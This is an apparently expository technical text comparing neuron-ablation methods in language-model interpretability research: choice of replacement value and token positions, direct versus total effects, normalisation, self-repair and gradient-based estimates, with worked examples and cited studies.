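Li and Janson want to measure the effect of deletion alone, so they ask how well the model could do without the component's information. They consider every replacement, constant or random, that is independent of the input. All of these delete the same information, so if one gives a higher loss than another, the extra loss must come from spoofing. The replacement with the lowest loss therefore gives the cleanest measurement.

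Among replacements that don't depend on the input, the best is a constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is the constant a, and let a* be the constant that minimises g. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, the average loss is the average of g(a) over the values drawn, which can't be lower than g(a*). So optimal ablation, which uses a*, never gives a higher loss than zero, mean or resample ablation on the same data, apart from any error in finding a*. This guarantee applies to the loss that a* minimises, not to task accuracy. It also doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement still depends on the input.

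Li and Janson measure loss against the intact model's predictions, so loss is lowest when the neuron's activation is unchanged and, for small changes, grows roughly with the square of the change. The optimal constant for a single neuron is therefore a weighted mean of its activations, in which tokens count for more if the model is more sensitive to the neuron there. If the model is equally sensitive at every token, this is the ordinary mean.

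For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on nine tokens out of ten and 3 on the tenth, where the same displacement does ten times as much damage. The mean is 1.2, but the optimal constant is about 2.05, which reduces the damage by about 42% compared with mean ablation. The neuron never takes either value, so the optimal constant need not be a typical activation.

Spoofing may not be the right name for everything above the optimal loss. When we zero the steady neuron from the table, nearly all the damage comes from removing a fixed offset. Li and Janson class this damage as spoofing because the offset doesn't depend on the input. That makes sense if we are asking what information the neuron carries, but less sense if we are asking whether the model still works without it.

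### Measured comparisons

Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement made a large difference when they ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was only 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation, 17.7% of the increase under resampling and 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation. By their argument, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

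Zeroing's ranking of the components also agreed least with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

These ratios may not carry over to single neurons. The replacement for a whole feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small is a vector, so gradient descent can adjust 768 numbers to reduce the loss, but it can adjust only one when replacing a single neuron. Fitting a constant also takes repeated passes through the data, and even this small model has 36,864 feed-forward neurons.

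Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen coordinates inside attention layers, in steps of 10% until none were left. Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly when intact. With half of these coordinates ablated, its accuracy was similar under peak ablation (51.3%), mean ablation (49.7%) and zero ablation (48.0%). Resampling reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%, but they took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, and a sample of ordinary text might have done less harm. In RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, peak ablation did worse than zero ablation when 90% of the coordinates were ablated, with accuracies of 6.4% and 11.2%.

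They chose attention layers partly because the activation function in a feed-forward layer biases its outputs towards positive values, which makes the analysis harder. For many ReLU neurons the peak is zero, or half a bin width above it, so peak ablation differs little from zero ablation. For a GELU neuron the peak can be near −0.17, the function's lowest value, because a fairly wide range of inputs gives almost exactly that output.

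Three studies from 2026 compare replacements on feed-forward neurons themselves. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated contribution, among those that supported the correct answer. They then ablated these neurons while the model performed other tasks. The table gives Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when both tasks came from the same domain.

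| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Counterfactual ablation did the most damage in every domain, two to four times as much as the next method. Han and colleagues expected this, because the counterfactual value is "not merely uninformative but actively misleading". A model that has to choose between "is" and "are" with no information about the subject can still guess right half the time, but if its neurons hold the values for a singular subject when the subject is plural, it can be wrong every time. The 19.6 points for language therefore include the effect of pushing the model towards the wrong answer, and don't measure the share of its ability that these neurons supply.

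Han and colleagues also chose the neurons in a way that favours the counterfactual method. Their score multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two paired prompts by an estimate of the model's sensitivity to that neuron, so it approximates the effect of replacing one activation with the other. A neuron that matters but has the same activation on both prompts scores zero. The evaluation wasn't circular, because it used other tasks, but tasks in the same domain often depend on similar contrasts.

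Zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation in language and physical reasoning, but less in the other two domains. The choice between them did not change the study's main conclusion that ablation harms tasks in the same domain more than tasks in other domains.

Li and Subramani found even closer agreement between zero and mean ablation. They studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they listed the top 10% of neurons by estimated importance, then kept the neurons in at least half the lists, usually hundreds or thousands. They ablated this set on 200 new examples, and separately ablated a random set of the same size. They define the set's necessity as the difference between the two resulting accuracies, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

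Average necessity was 0.49 under both zero and mean ablation with one method of estimating importance, and 0.50 under zero and 0.45 under mean with another. The comparison with a random set probably helps to explain this agreement, because any general damage from zeroing a few thousand neurons lowers both accuracies and partly cancels in the difference. The raw losses of accuracy agreed less well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 between zero and mean ablation across pairs of tasks. Some individual gaps were also larger than the average ones. With the second method, the necessity of the sets in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model fell from 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.36 under mean ablation.

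The third study supports using zero. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it to give responses people prefer. They trained six small models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, to reward helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three random seeds each. In each reward model, they ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation, then measured how often the model scored the preferred response above the rejected one.

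In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and training objective, accuracy varied more under mean ablation than under zero ablation, usually by a wide margin. For the smallest SmolLM2 model trained on helpfulness, Tanwar and Atanasova report a variance of 42.7 under mean ablation and 1.75 under zero ablation. They used zero ablation for the rest of the study because its results were more stable.

Some of the mean-ablation accuracies are odd. One model scored 6.7%, although guessing between two responses would give about 50%. Losing information can't explain a score that low, so either the ablated model consistently scored the wrong response higher, or it gave both responses the same score in many pairs and the evaluation counted ties as errors. Another model scored 79.4% after mean ablation, higher than the 72.1% its intact versions averaged on validation data.

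This design differs from the other two in three ways. Tanwar and Atanasova ablated 10% of all neurons, about a hundred times the share in Han and colleagues' study, and the more neurons we fix at their means, the less the combined state resembles anything the model produces on real text. They also chose neurons for high average activation, so mean ablation holds thousands of neurons at high values even at tokens where their activations would normally be low. Finally, they measured a reward model's accuracy, which depends only on the difference between two scores. If zeroing removes a large constant offset and this shifts both scores equally, accuracy doesn't change, so it may not reflect the damage that makes zeroing look bad elsewhere.

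Zero and mean ablation therefore seem to give similar results for sets of neurons selected by their estimated effect on a task, at least when averaged over many tasks and models. The reward-model result is a good reason not to assume that this holds for neurons chosen by average activation, or that mean ablation always disrupts the model less. A researcher choosing between them could run both, since the second run takes no more compute than the first.

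### Which token positions to ablate

Researchers also have to choose the token positions where they apply the replacement, which may be every position, only the last one, or every position but the first.

Ablating a neuron at every token position captures all of its contributions, including those that reach the answer indirectly. In "The keys on the table", a neuron might respond to the plural at "keys", and attention layers might then carry this information to "table", where the model predicts the verb. If we ablate the neuron only at "table", we leave that contribution intact. Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so their method can't select a neuron that acts only at "keys".

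Ablating the neuron only at the last position measures only what it adds at the point where the model produces its answer. In a left-to-right model, the change can't affect earlier positions, so it can affect the prediction only through later layers at that position. The measured effect is easier to interpret but may be much smaller.

The first position is a special case because many attention heads use it as a sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is useful to the head, the weight often goes to the first token. Li and Subramani describe one head in Llama-3.2-3B that gives the beginning-of-text token 7.9 times as much attention as it gives the body of the prompt. Activations at this position can be far outside the normal range.

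Liu and colleagues therefore exempt the first position when they zero neurons that are more active on stories. They argue that ablating neurons there would mainly measure damage to the attention sink, which would affect stories and other texts alike. Gemma and Llama automatically start each text with a special token. GPT-2 doesn't, so they add one to ensure the exempted position never holds a word of the text. They also exclude this position when they average each neuron's activations.

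Whether exempting the first position from ablation matters depends on the replacement value. The first position can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same special token, each neuron's activation there is constant and equal to its mean. Mean ablation with a separate mean for each position therefore changes nothing there. Counterfactual ablation also changes nothing at the first position, or at any other position before the first word that differs between the paired prompts.

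Zeroing does change it, and so does using a single mean over all positions. The single mean can also disrupt other positions. If a neuron's activation is 500 at the first position and 0 at the next 99, its mean is 5. Mean ablation would then reduce the activation at the sink from 500 to 5 and add 5v_k at the other 99 positions, where the neuron normally contributes nothing.

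## From the layer's output to the model's output

Zeroing neuron k subtracts u_k v_k from the residual stream at one token position. Later layers only add to the stream, so this difference persists until the final state, from which the model computes its logits. But later layers also take their input from the stream, so the difference changes what they add. For example, the input to neuron j in a later feed-forward layer changes by about −u_k(v_k · w_j)/s, where w_j is j's input weight vector and s is the number the model divides the stream by to normalise it. Attention layers can also carry the change to later positions.

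### Direct and total effects

To measure the total effect of an ablation, we replace the neuron's activation and let the rest of the model run as usual. To measure the direct effect, we also hold every other component's output at its original value, so that only the change in the layer's output reaches the model's output. Both definitions come from causal inference, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain how they apply to language models in *The Hydra Effect*.

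The direct effect has a simple formula. Let h be the final residual vector at one position, and let e_t be the column of the unembedding matrix, the model's last matrix, that belongs to token t. The final normalisation divides h by its root mean square, s, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which we can absorb into e_t. Apart from constants, the token's logit is

logit_t = (h · e_t) / s

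GPT-2 and its generation also subtract the mean of h, but this step is linear, so the weights can absorb it too. One of the terms in h is u_k v_k. If we remove that term and hold s fixed, the logit changes by

−u_k (v_k · e_t) / s

With an activation of 2, a dot product of 0.9 and a scale of 3, setting the activation to zero lowers the logit by 2 × 0.9 / 3 = 0.6. If the activation is set to r instead of zero, the calculation uses u_k − r in place of u_k.

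Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the change in a single logit can be misleading. We can avoid this by replacing e_t with e_A − e_B, which compares two candidate tokens. McGrath and colleagues instead subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

A neuron has a direct effect only on the prediction at its own position, so a neuron that acts at "keys" in "The keys on the table" has no direct effect on the verb, however large its total effect. Researchers often define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues instead define it by a separate experiment, in which the component keeps its original value and everything after it takes the value it would have had after the ablation. Because the model is nonlinear, the direct effect and this indirect effect may not add up to the total.

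How a neuron affects the model's output depends heavily on its layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, a 28-layer model, adds two numbers below 100. They used a gradient estimate of total effect to pick out the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of those in the model. Around 700 of these accounted for 80% of the set's direct effect on the answer, and 84% of those 700 came after layer 18. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 helped compute the sum, which later layers read out. Because these neurons acted mainly through those later layers, ranking neurons by direct effect would have missed much of the computation.

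### The neuron that promotes "an"

The dot product in the formula depends only on the weights, so we can compute it for every neuron and token without running the model. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) uses it to find "next-token neurons", whose write vectors align strongly with one token's embedding. (GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.) In GPT-2 large, the highest-scoring neuron for each token tends to be in a late layer.

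The best-known example is neuron 892 in layer 31 of that model, which promotes the token "an". The researchers who found it gave the model a prompt about picking an apple, and it predicted "an" with a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model preferred "a". They then reran the lemon prompt with one activation at a time copied from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference between "an" and "a" each copy restored. Copying neuron 892 alone restored 50%. Copying all 5,120 neurons in the layer restored 49%, so the other 5,119 had almost no net effect.

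This experiment restores a neuron rather than ablating it. It shows that the neuron can supply half of the difference when the rest of the model is processing "lemon". Ablating the neuron on the apple prompt might reduce the difference by more or less than half, since other neurons also promote "an" and four more blocks can respond to the change.

The researchers also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model's top prediction was "an" more often when the neuron's activation was higher, and always "an" at the highest activations. This correlation supports a link between the neuron and the word outside the original prompt, but it doesn't establish causation.

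### How the final normalisation changes the result

Holding s fixed makes the formula simple, but an actual ablation changes s. In the following example, the final residual vector has two coordinates, and the correct token's logit depends only on the first.

| | Residual vector | Scale s | Logit of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | (7, 17) | 13 | 7 |
| Neuron removed, scale held fixed | (6, 6) | 13 | 6 |
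| Neuron removed, scale recomputed | (6, 6) | 6 | 13 |

The unembedding vector here is (13, 0), and the neuron contributes (1, 11). Ablating the neuron raises the correct logit from 7 to 13, although losing its direct effect of +1 would by itself lower the logit to 6. The logit rises because removing the neuron makes the residual vector much shorter, and the normalisation then enlarges what is left.

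Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separate the two changes. If the direct effect of the ablation is D, and the scale goes from s to s′ while later layers stay fixed, the logit changes by

(s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × D

In the example, this is 8.17 − 2.17 = 6. Much smaller changes in scale also matter, because the existing logit is usually far larger than one component's contribution. With a logit of 15 and a direct effect of −0.3, a ratio s/s′ of 1.02 cancels the effect almost completely.

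Ablation usually shortens the residual vector, because the components that add to it often point in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda tested this on an attention head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The LayerNorm scale fell on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been promoting the correct token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the scale.

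The problem remains even for a unit as small as a neuron. For a small contribution, the fractional change in scale is about −u_k(h · v_k)/‖h‖². The direct effect is also proportional to u_k, so halving the activation halves both changes and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much freezing the scale matters for attention heads in GPT-2 small. They define the direct effect with the scale recomputed, and treat the frozen version as an approximation to it. On 1,000 sequences, the two differed by an average of 49% of the direct effect's size. When they retrained the model to use a fixed divisor, the difference was necessarily zero. The term "direct effect" can therefore refer to two noticeably different quantities in different papers.

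### Entropy neurons

Some neurons act mainly by changing the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which have long write vectors but very little direct effect on any logit. (The entropy of a prediction measures how widely its probability is spread.) These neurons have little direct effect because they write almost entirely into dimensions of the residual stream that barely influence the logits through the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such dimensions out of 768. Writing into them lengthens the residual vector, so the normalisation shrinks every logit and the model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top prediction.

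The researchers replaced the activations of single final-layer neurons with their means and measured the average absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen. No layers follow, so any gap between the two results comes from the scale. The gap was not significant for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It was large for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the frozen-scale effect was a small fraction of the total effect.

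The result for random neurons seems to conflict with the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues report, but the experiments differ. Baroni and colleagues removed each head's whole output, including the constant part that mean ablation keeps, and removing that part may account for much of the change in scale. They also measured the correct token's logit rather than the loss. Rescaling can move all the logits together, which changes the correct token's logit but not the probabilities. Freezing the scale is probably a reasonable approximation for most final-layer neurons under mean ablation, provided the researcher checks for exceptions.

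Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small is one of the strongest entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice, so that it could predict the second half with confidence. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its mean over the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same kind of intervention slightly lowered the loss where the model was right and sharply raised it where the model was confidently wrong. For example, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron limited the loss when a different token followed.

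Averaging these changes could hide the neuron's effect. If removing a neuron lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of nine tokens and raises it by 0.9 on the tenth, the average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 0.18.

Baroni and colleagues confirmed that entropy neurons are inactive in their retrained models, where the divisor is fixed. On filtered text, those models had losses only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparable model. Retraining GPT-2 to work without this mechanism therefore raises its average loss only slightly, although the entropy neurons in the original model have measurable effects.

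### Neurons for completing a Sudoku cell

A model trained on Sudoku is a cleaner case than most language models, because we know exactly which outputs a neuron ought to affect. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to write out solutions one placement at a time. Each of its 729 placement tokens names a cell and a digit. They found 91 neurons in the last layer that activate when exactly one digit remains possible for a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

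Projected through the unembedding matrix, with the normalisation included, the write vectors raise the logits of all nine digits for the neuron's own cell almost equally, by an average of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10 across digits. The average change for other empty cells is −0.02. Earlier layers have already determined the digit, so the neuron doesn't need to distinguish between digits. Just before the last feed-forward layer, the correct digit ranked first among the nine in 98.77% of cases.

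To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. They mean-ablated the one or two neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The logit for the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66.

The drop of 11.4 is nearly four times the 3.00 calculated from the weights, most likely because the projection leaves out the activation. An activation about 3.8 above its mean would account for the difference, and the researchers had selected neurons whose average activation rises by at least 3 when only one digit remains. The small rise for the other cell probably comes mostly from the final normalisation, because the ablated neurons write almost nothing towards that cell and there is no later layer for the ablation to affect.

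### What each readout measures

The measured effect of the Sudoku ablation depends heavily on the readout. The logit difference between the two correct placements changes by about 12. But the difference between the correct digit and the other eight digits for the same cell hardly changes, because the neuron promotes all nine equally. The model's accuracy at solving puzzles might not change either, because filling the other cell first is also a valid move.

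KL divergence, another common readout, compares the whole output distribution before and after ablation. For each token in the vocabulary, we take the log of the intact model's probability divided by the ablated model's probability, then average them using the intact probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the distributions match and positive otherwise.

The table shows four hypothetical ablations. In the intact model, the correct token has a logit of 4, a rival has 3 and a third token has 0.

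| Logits after ablation | Change in correct logit | Change in lead over rival | Change in loss | KL divergence | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | −2 | −0.5 | +0.23 | 0.07 | Correct |
| 4, 3, 3.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.35 | 0.31 | Correct |
| 5, 5.5, 0 | +1 | −1.5 | +0.65 | 0.27 | Wrong |

In the first row, all the logits fall by the same amount, so the output probabilities don't change. In the second, the ablation halves the logits, which makes the model less confident. In the third, the ablation promotes a token the researcher wasn't tracking, so the logit difference doesn't reflect this. In the last, the correct token's logit rises, but a competing token's logit rises more, and the model gets the answer wrong.

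Something like the last case may explain a puzzle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition study. They found that mean-ablating some large sets of neurons raised the correct answer's logit on average, yet accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. Their "logit difference" compares the correct answer's logit in two runs, so it doesn't include the logits of wrong answers. They hypothesize that the ablation boosts the correct answer greatly on some problems and not at all on others. That would raise the average without correcting any errors, but for accuracy to fall, a wrong answer must also overtake the right one on some problems. They also restricted their patching experiments to problems that the model already solved. If this comparison used the same problems, accuracy could only stay the same or fall, even if the logit rose. They did not investigate the result further.

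The loss depends on every token's logit, but only through the probability of the correct token at each position. If an ablation moves probability from one wrong token to another, the loss stays the same while the KL divergence is positive. However, KL divergence doesn't show whether the change helped. Ablating an entropy neuron gives a positive KL divergence both at positions where the ablation improves the prediction and at positions where it makes the prediction much worse.

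Accuracy measures what users usually care about, but it changes only when the model's top-ranked token changes, so it is a poor readout for a single neuron. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The main exception was removing the first layer, which was catastrophic. If a model's top prediction usually stays the same when an entire layer is removed, it will seldom change when we remove one of that layer's thousands of neurons. Lad and colleagues therefore also recorded the loss, the KL divergence and the change in entropy.

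### Which tokens to score

A loss readout also depends on which tokens we include. In the reasoning models that Mishra tested, the answer tokens carried almost no signal. Removing the reasoning from the context raised the loss on those tokens by 1.24 to 1.65.

Mishra then tested whether the choice of tokens affects pruning, using attention heads partly because the effects of single neurons were too small to measure reliably. Mishra ranked the heads by how much ablating them raised the loss on either answer tokens or reasoning tokens, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. In the two models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower when the ranking used answer tokens than when it used reasoning tokens.

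The lack of signal in the answer tokens may not be the main reason. Mishra also ranked the heads by the loss on the answer with the reasoning removed, which leaves plenty of loss to measure. Pruning by that ranking was just as bad, with accuracy 27.6 and 35.9 points below the ranking based on reasoning tokens. Guessing an answer may depend on different heads from producing the reasoning. To find which components support a behaviour, researchers should therefore score the tokens in which the model carries out that behaviour, and check that the loss on them isn't already close to zero.

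Loss on the reasoning tokens can still fall when accuracy falls. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model, pruning by the answer-token ranking gave accuracy 20.5 points lower but reduced the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.35. This evidence is weak, because the experiment had only three random seeds and the 95% interval for the accuracy difference ran from −7.4 to 38.4 points.

### How later layers respond

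Even with a suitable readout, the total effect can be much smaller than the direct effect because later components offset part of the damage. This is called self-repair. A later component may contribute more when an earlier one is missing, or it may have been cancelling part of the earlier one's output and stop once that output is removed. Rushing and Nanda call the second kind anti-erasure and give an example. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3x.

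With a backup, the ablated model produces the result in a different way, so a component can have a small total effect even if it was responsible for most of the result in the intact model. With anti-erasure, the component's net contribution in the intact model was only 0.3x, and the total effect measures this correctly.

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and tracked the model's top prediction on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.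 The model was trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and that researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

Removing a whole layer is a large change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They calculate self-repair as the change in the correct logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Changes in the final scale offset very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

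In their study, single neurons helped compensate for ablated attention heads. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that responded most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Many of these neurons had been suppressing the correct token and did so less after the ablation. Different neurons responded to different text. When the researchers ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens they studied.

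The best evidence on ablating single neurons comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026). In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that had a large effect on the verdict. When they gave these neurons the activations they had on the opposite kind of statement, the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell by 53% to 57%. This is a counterfactual ablation and, as with others of that kind, merely removing the neurons' information would probably reduce the margin less.

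The researchers then varied the core signal gradually instead of switching it off. They define a dose, λ, that is 1 when a core neuron has its normal activation, −1 when it has its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much various later units, including single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. If a unit were a backup that switches on after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

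contribution = baseline + γλ

Of 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning that the unit contributed more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron with a negative slope contributed −2.1 to the margin in the intact model. Its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal, although they reached the highest values only by pushing the core neurons far outside their normal range.

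Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition exists before any ablation, which favours anti-erasure over backups. They also found that the magnitude of a unit's response correlated with how closely its input weights aligned with the core neuron's write vector (rank correlation 0.73), as expected if the later units read the core neuron's output directly. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This figure isn't directly comparable to Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which is a share of an attention head's direct effect.

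Their dose scale also shows that zeroing a neuron can reverse its signal on one input and strengthen it on another. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. For the true statement, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2, which goes past the neuron's activation on the false one. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the neuron's usual signal. Zeroing would push both verdicts towards "false", and later units would respond in opposite directions in the two cases.

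Ahmad and colleagues show that later units oppose some important neurons, but not how much of a typical neuron's effect those units cancel. They chose the later units because their write vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the 52 negative slopes out of 68 don't measure how common opposition is in general. The core neurons were also unusual, since one or two of them could change the verdict margin by half. Stolfo and colleagues tested randomly chosen neurons, but only in the final layer, which has no later layers to compensate.

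## Estimating ablation effects from gradients

At 20 forward passes a second, ablating every feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take more than six hours for a single text. The number of passes grows if we treat each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such units for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B in *AtP*. Researchers therefore usually use gradients to estimate the effects of all the neurons at once, then ablate only those with the highest scores.

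### The first-order estimate

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y at one token position. It has d coordinates, and each one is the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate of y increases. A small change Δy in the output therefore changes the loss by about g · Δy. Zeroing neuron k changes the output by −u_k v_k, so

change in loss ≈ −u_k (v_k · g)

The dot product v_k · g is the derivative of the loss with respect to u_k. Backpropagation computes this derivative for every neuron at every position in one backward pass. If we set the activation to r instead of zero, the estimate is (r − u_k)(v_k · g). Attribution patching sets r to the neuron's activation on a matched prompt, which requires a second forward pass to compute. To estimate the effect of ablating the neuron at every position, we add up the estimates for each position.

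The gradient includes how later layers would respond to a small change, so this estimates the total effect. The same method works for other readouts, such as a logit difference, if we take the gradient of that readout instead.

The size of the estimate is the impact score, |u_k| × ‖v_k‖, multiplied by the length of g and by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between v_k and g. In the earlier three-neuron layer, the activations were 2, 0.5 and −1, and the write vectors were (0.4, −0.3), (3, 4) and (0, 1). If g is (−0.4, 0.3), zeroing each neuron in turn changes the loss by an estimated 0.5, 0 and 0.3. Neuron 2 has by far the largest impact score, but its estimate is 0 because its write vector is at a right angle to the gradient.

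### Averaging over text, and the loss proxy

The estimates can be positive at some tokens and negative at others, and for the ordinary training loss they tend to cancel. The layer's output contains the term u_k v_k, so the gradient of the total loss with respect to the write vector v_k is the sum of u_k g over all positions. The dot product of this gradient with v_k is the sum of u_k (v_k · g), which is minus the sum of our estimates. Training pushes the gradient towards zero, so in a fully trained model the estimates for any neuron would add up to about zero over the training text, with a small remainder from weight decay. This would be true even if removing the neuron greatly increased the loss. Real models are not trained to this point, but the signed average of the estimates for the ordinary loss is still a poor way to rank neurons.

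One solution is to average the absolute values. Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues (2025) do this in *GLASS* to decide which neurons a phone or other small device can skip while generating text. Kramár and colleagues also take absolute values before averaging over prompts.

Another is to use the next term of the Taylor expansion, which depends on the curvature of the loss:

change in loss ≈ g · Δy + ½ Δyᵀ H Δy

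H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to y. It has d² entries, so computing it in full is impractical. The Fisher approximation replaces it with the average of g gᵀ, the outer product of the gradient with itself. For a model trained on log-likelihood, the two are closely related when the model's predicted probabilities match the data. If we drop the first term because it averages out, and put −u_k v_k in place of Δy, we get the loss proxy of Cherilyn and Safaai:

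LP_k = ½ E[(u_k v_k · g)²]

where E is the average over tokens. This uses the same product as the first-order estimate, squared before averaging, so it also takes only one backward pass per text.

As with the impact score, squaring gives more weight to rare, large values, so importance appears more concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of neurons in a layer held 40.2% of the total when Cherilyn and Safaai averaged the squares, and 4.9% when they averaged the absolute values. The small group of neurons that dominates in their study therefore does so partly because they averaged squares. The neurons this proxy ranks highest overlap only weakly with those that have the largest activations.

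### When the gradient is nearly zero

The layer's output is linear in u_k, so the first-order estimate is exact up to that output. All the estimate's errors come from the later layers, the final normalisation and the conversion to a loss.

The curvature of the loss can cause a large error in the first-order estimate. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, and the correct one's logit is higher by x. The loss is then ln(1 + e^−x), which is nearly flat when x is large. If the lead is 6 and one neuron contributes 8 to it, zeroing the neuron gives a lead of −2, and the loss rises from 0.002 to 2.127. But the slope at a lead of 6 is only −0.0025, so the estimated rise is 8 × 0.0025, or about 0.02, which is less than a hundredth of the true effect. The reasoning models that Mishra tested had almost no loss on their answer tokens, so estimates from gradients taken there would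 have this problem.

Using the logit difference as the readout removes this error, because in the example the logit difference is linear in the neuron's contribution. It doesn't help with similar flat regions inside later layers, such as where an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by sampling the gradient at several points. We move the activation in a straight line from the baseline r to its actual value, compute the gradient at each step, average the results, and multiply by r − u_k. With enough steps, this gives the exact ablation effect for a single neuron, because the integral of a derivative is the total change. The table compares several estimates for the example above.

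| Method | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Actual ablation | 2.12 |
| First-order estimate | 0.02 |
| First-order estimate plus the curvature term | 0.10 |
| The same correction applied in five steps | 2.07 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.78 |

For a single neuron, integrated gradients with ten steps takes far more computation than the one forward pass needed to ablate it. The method saves computation only if many neurons are moved together from their original values to their ablated values, so that they share the same passes. Each neuron's gradient is then averaged over states in which the other neurons are also partly ablated, so the guarantee of exactness applies to the group as a whole but not to each neuron. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or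 more.

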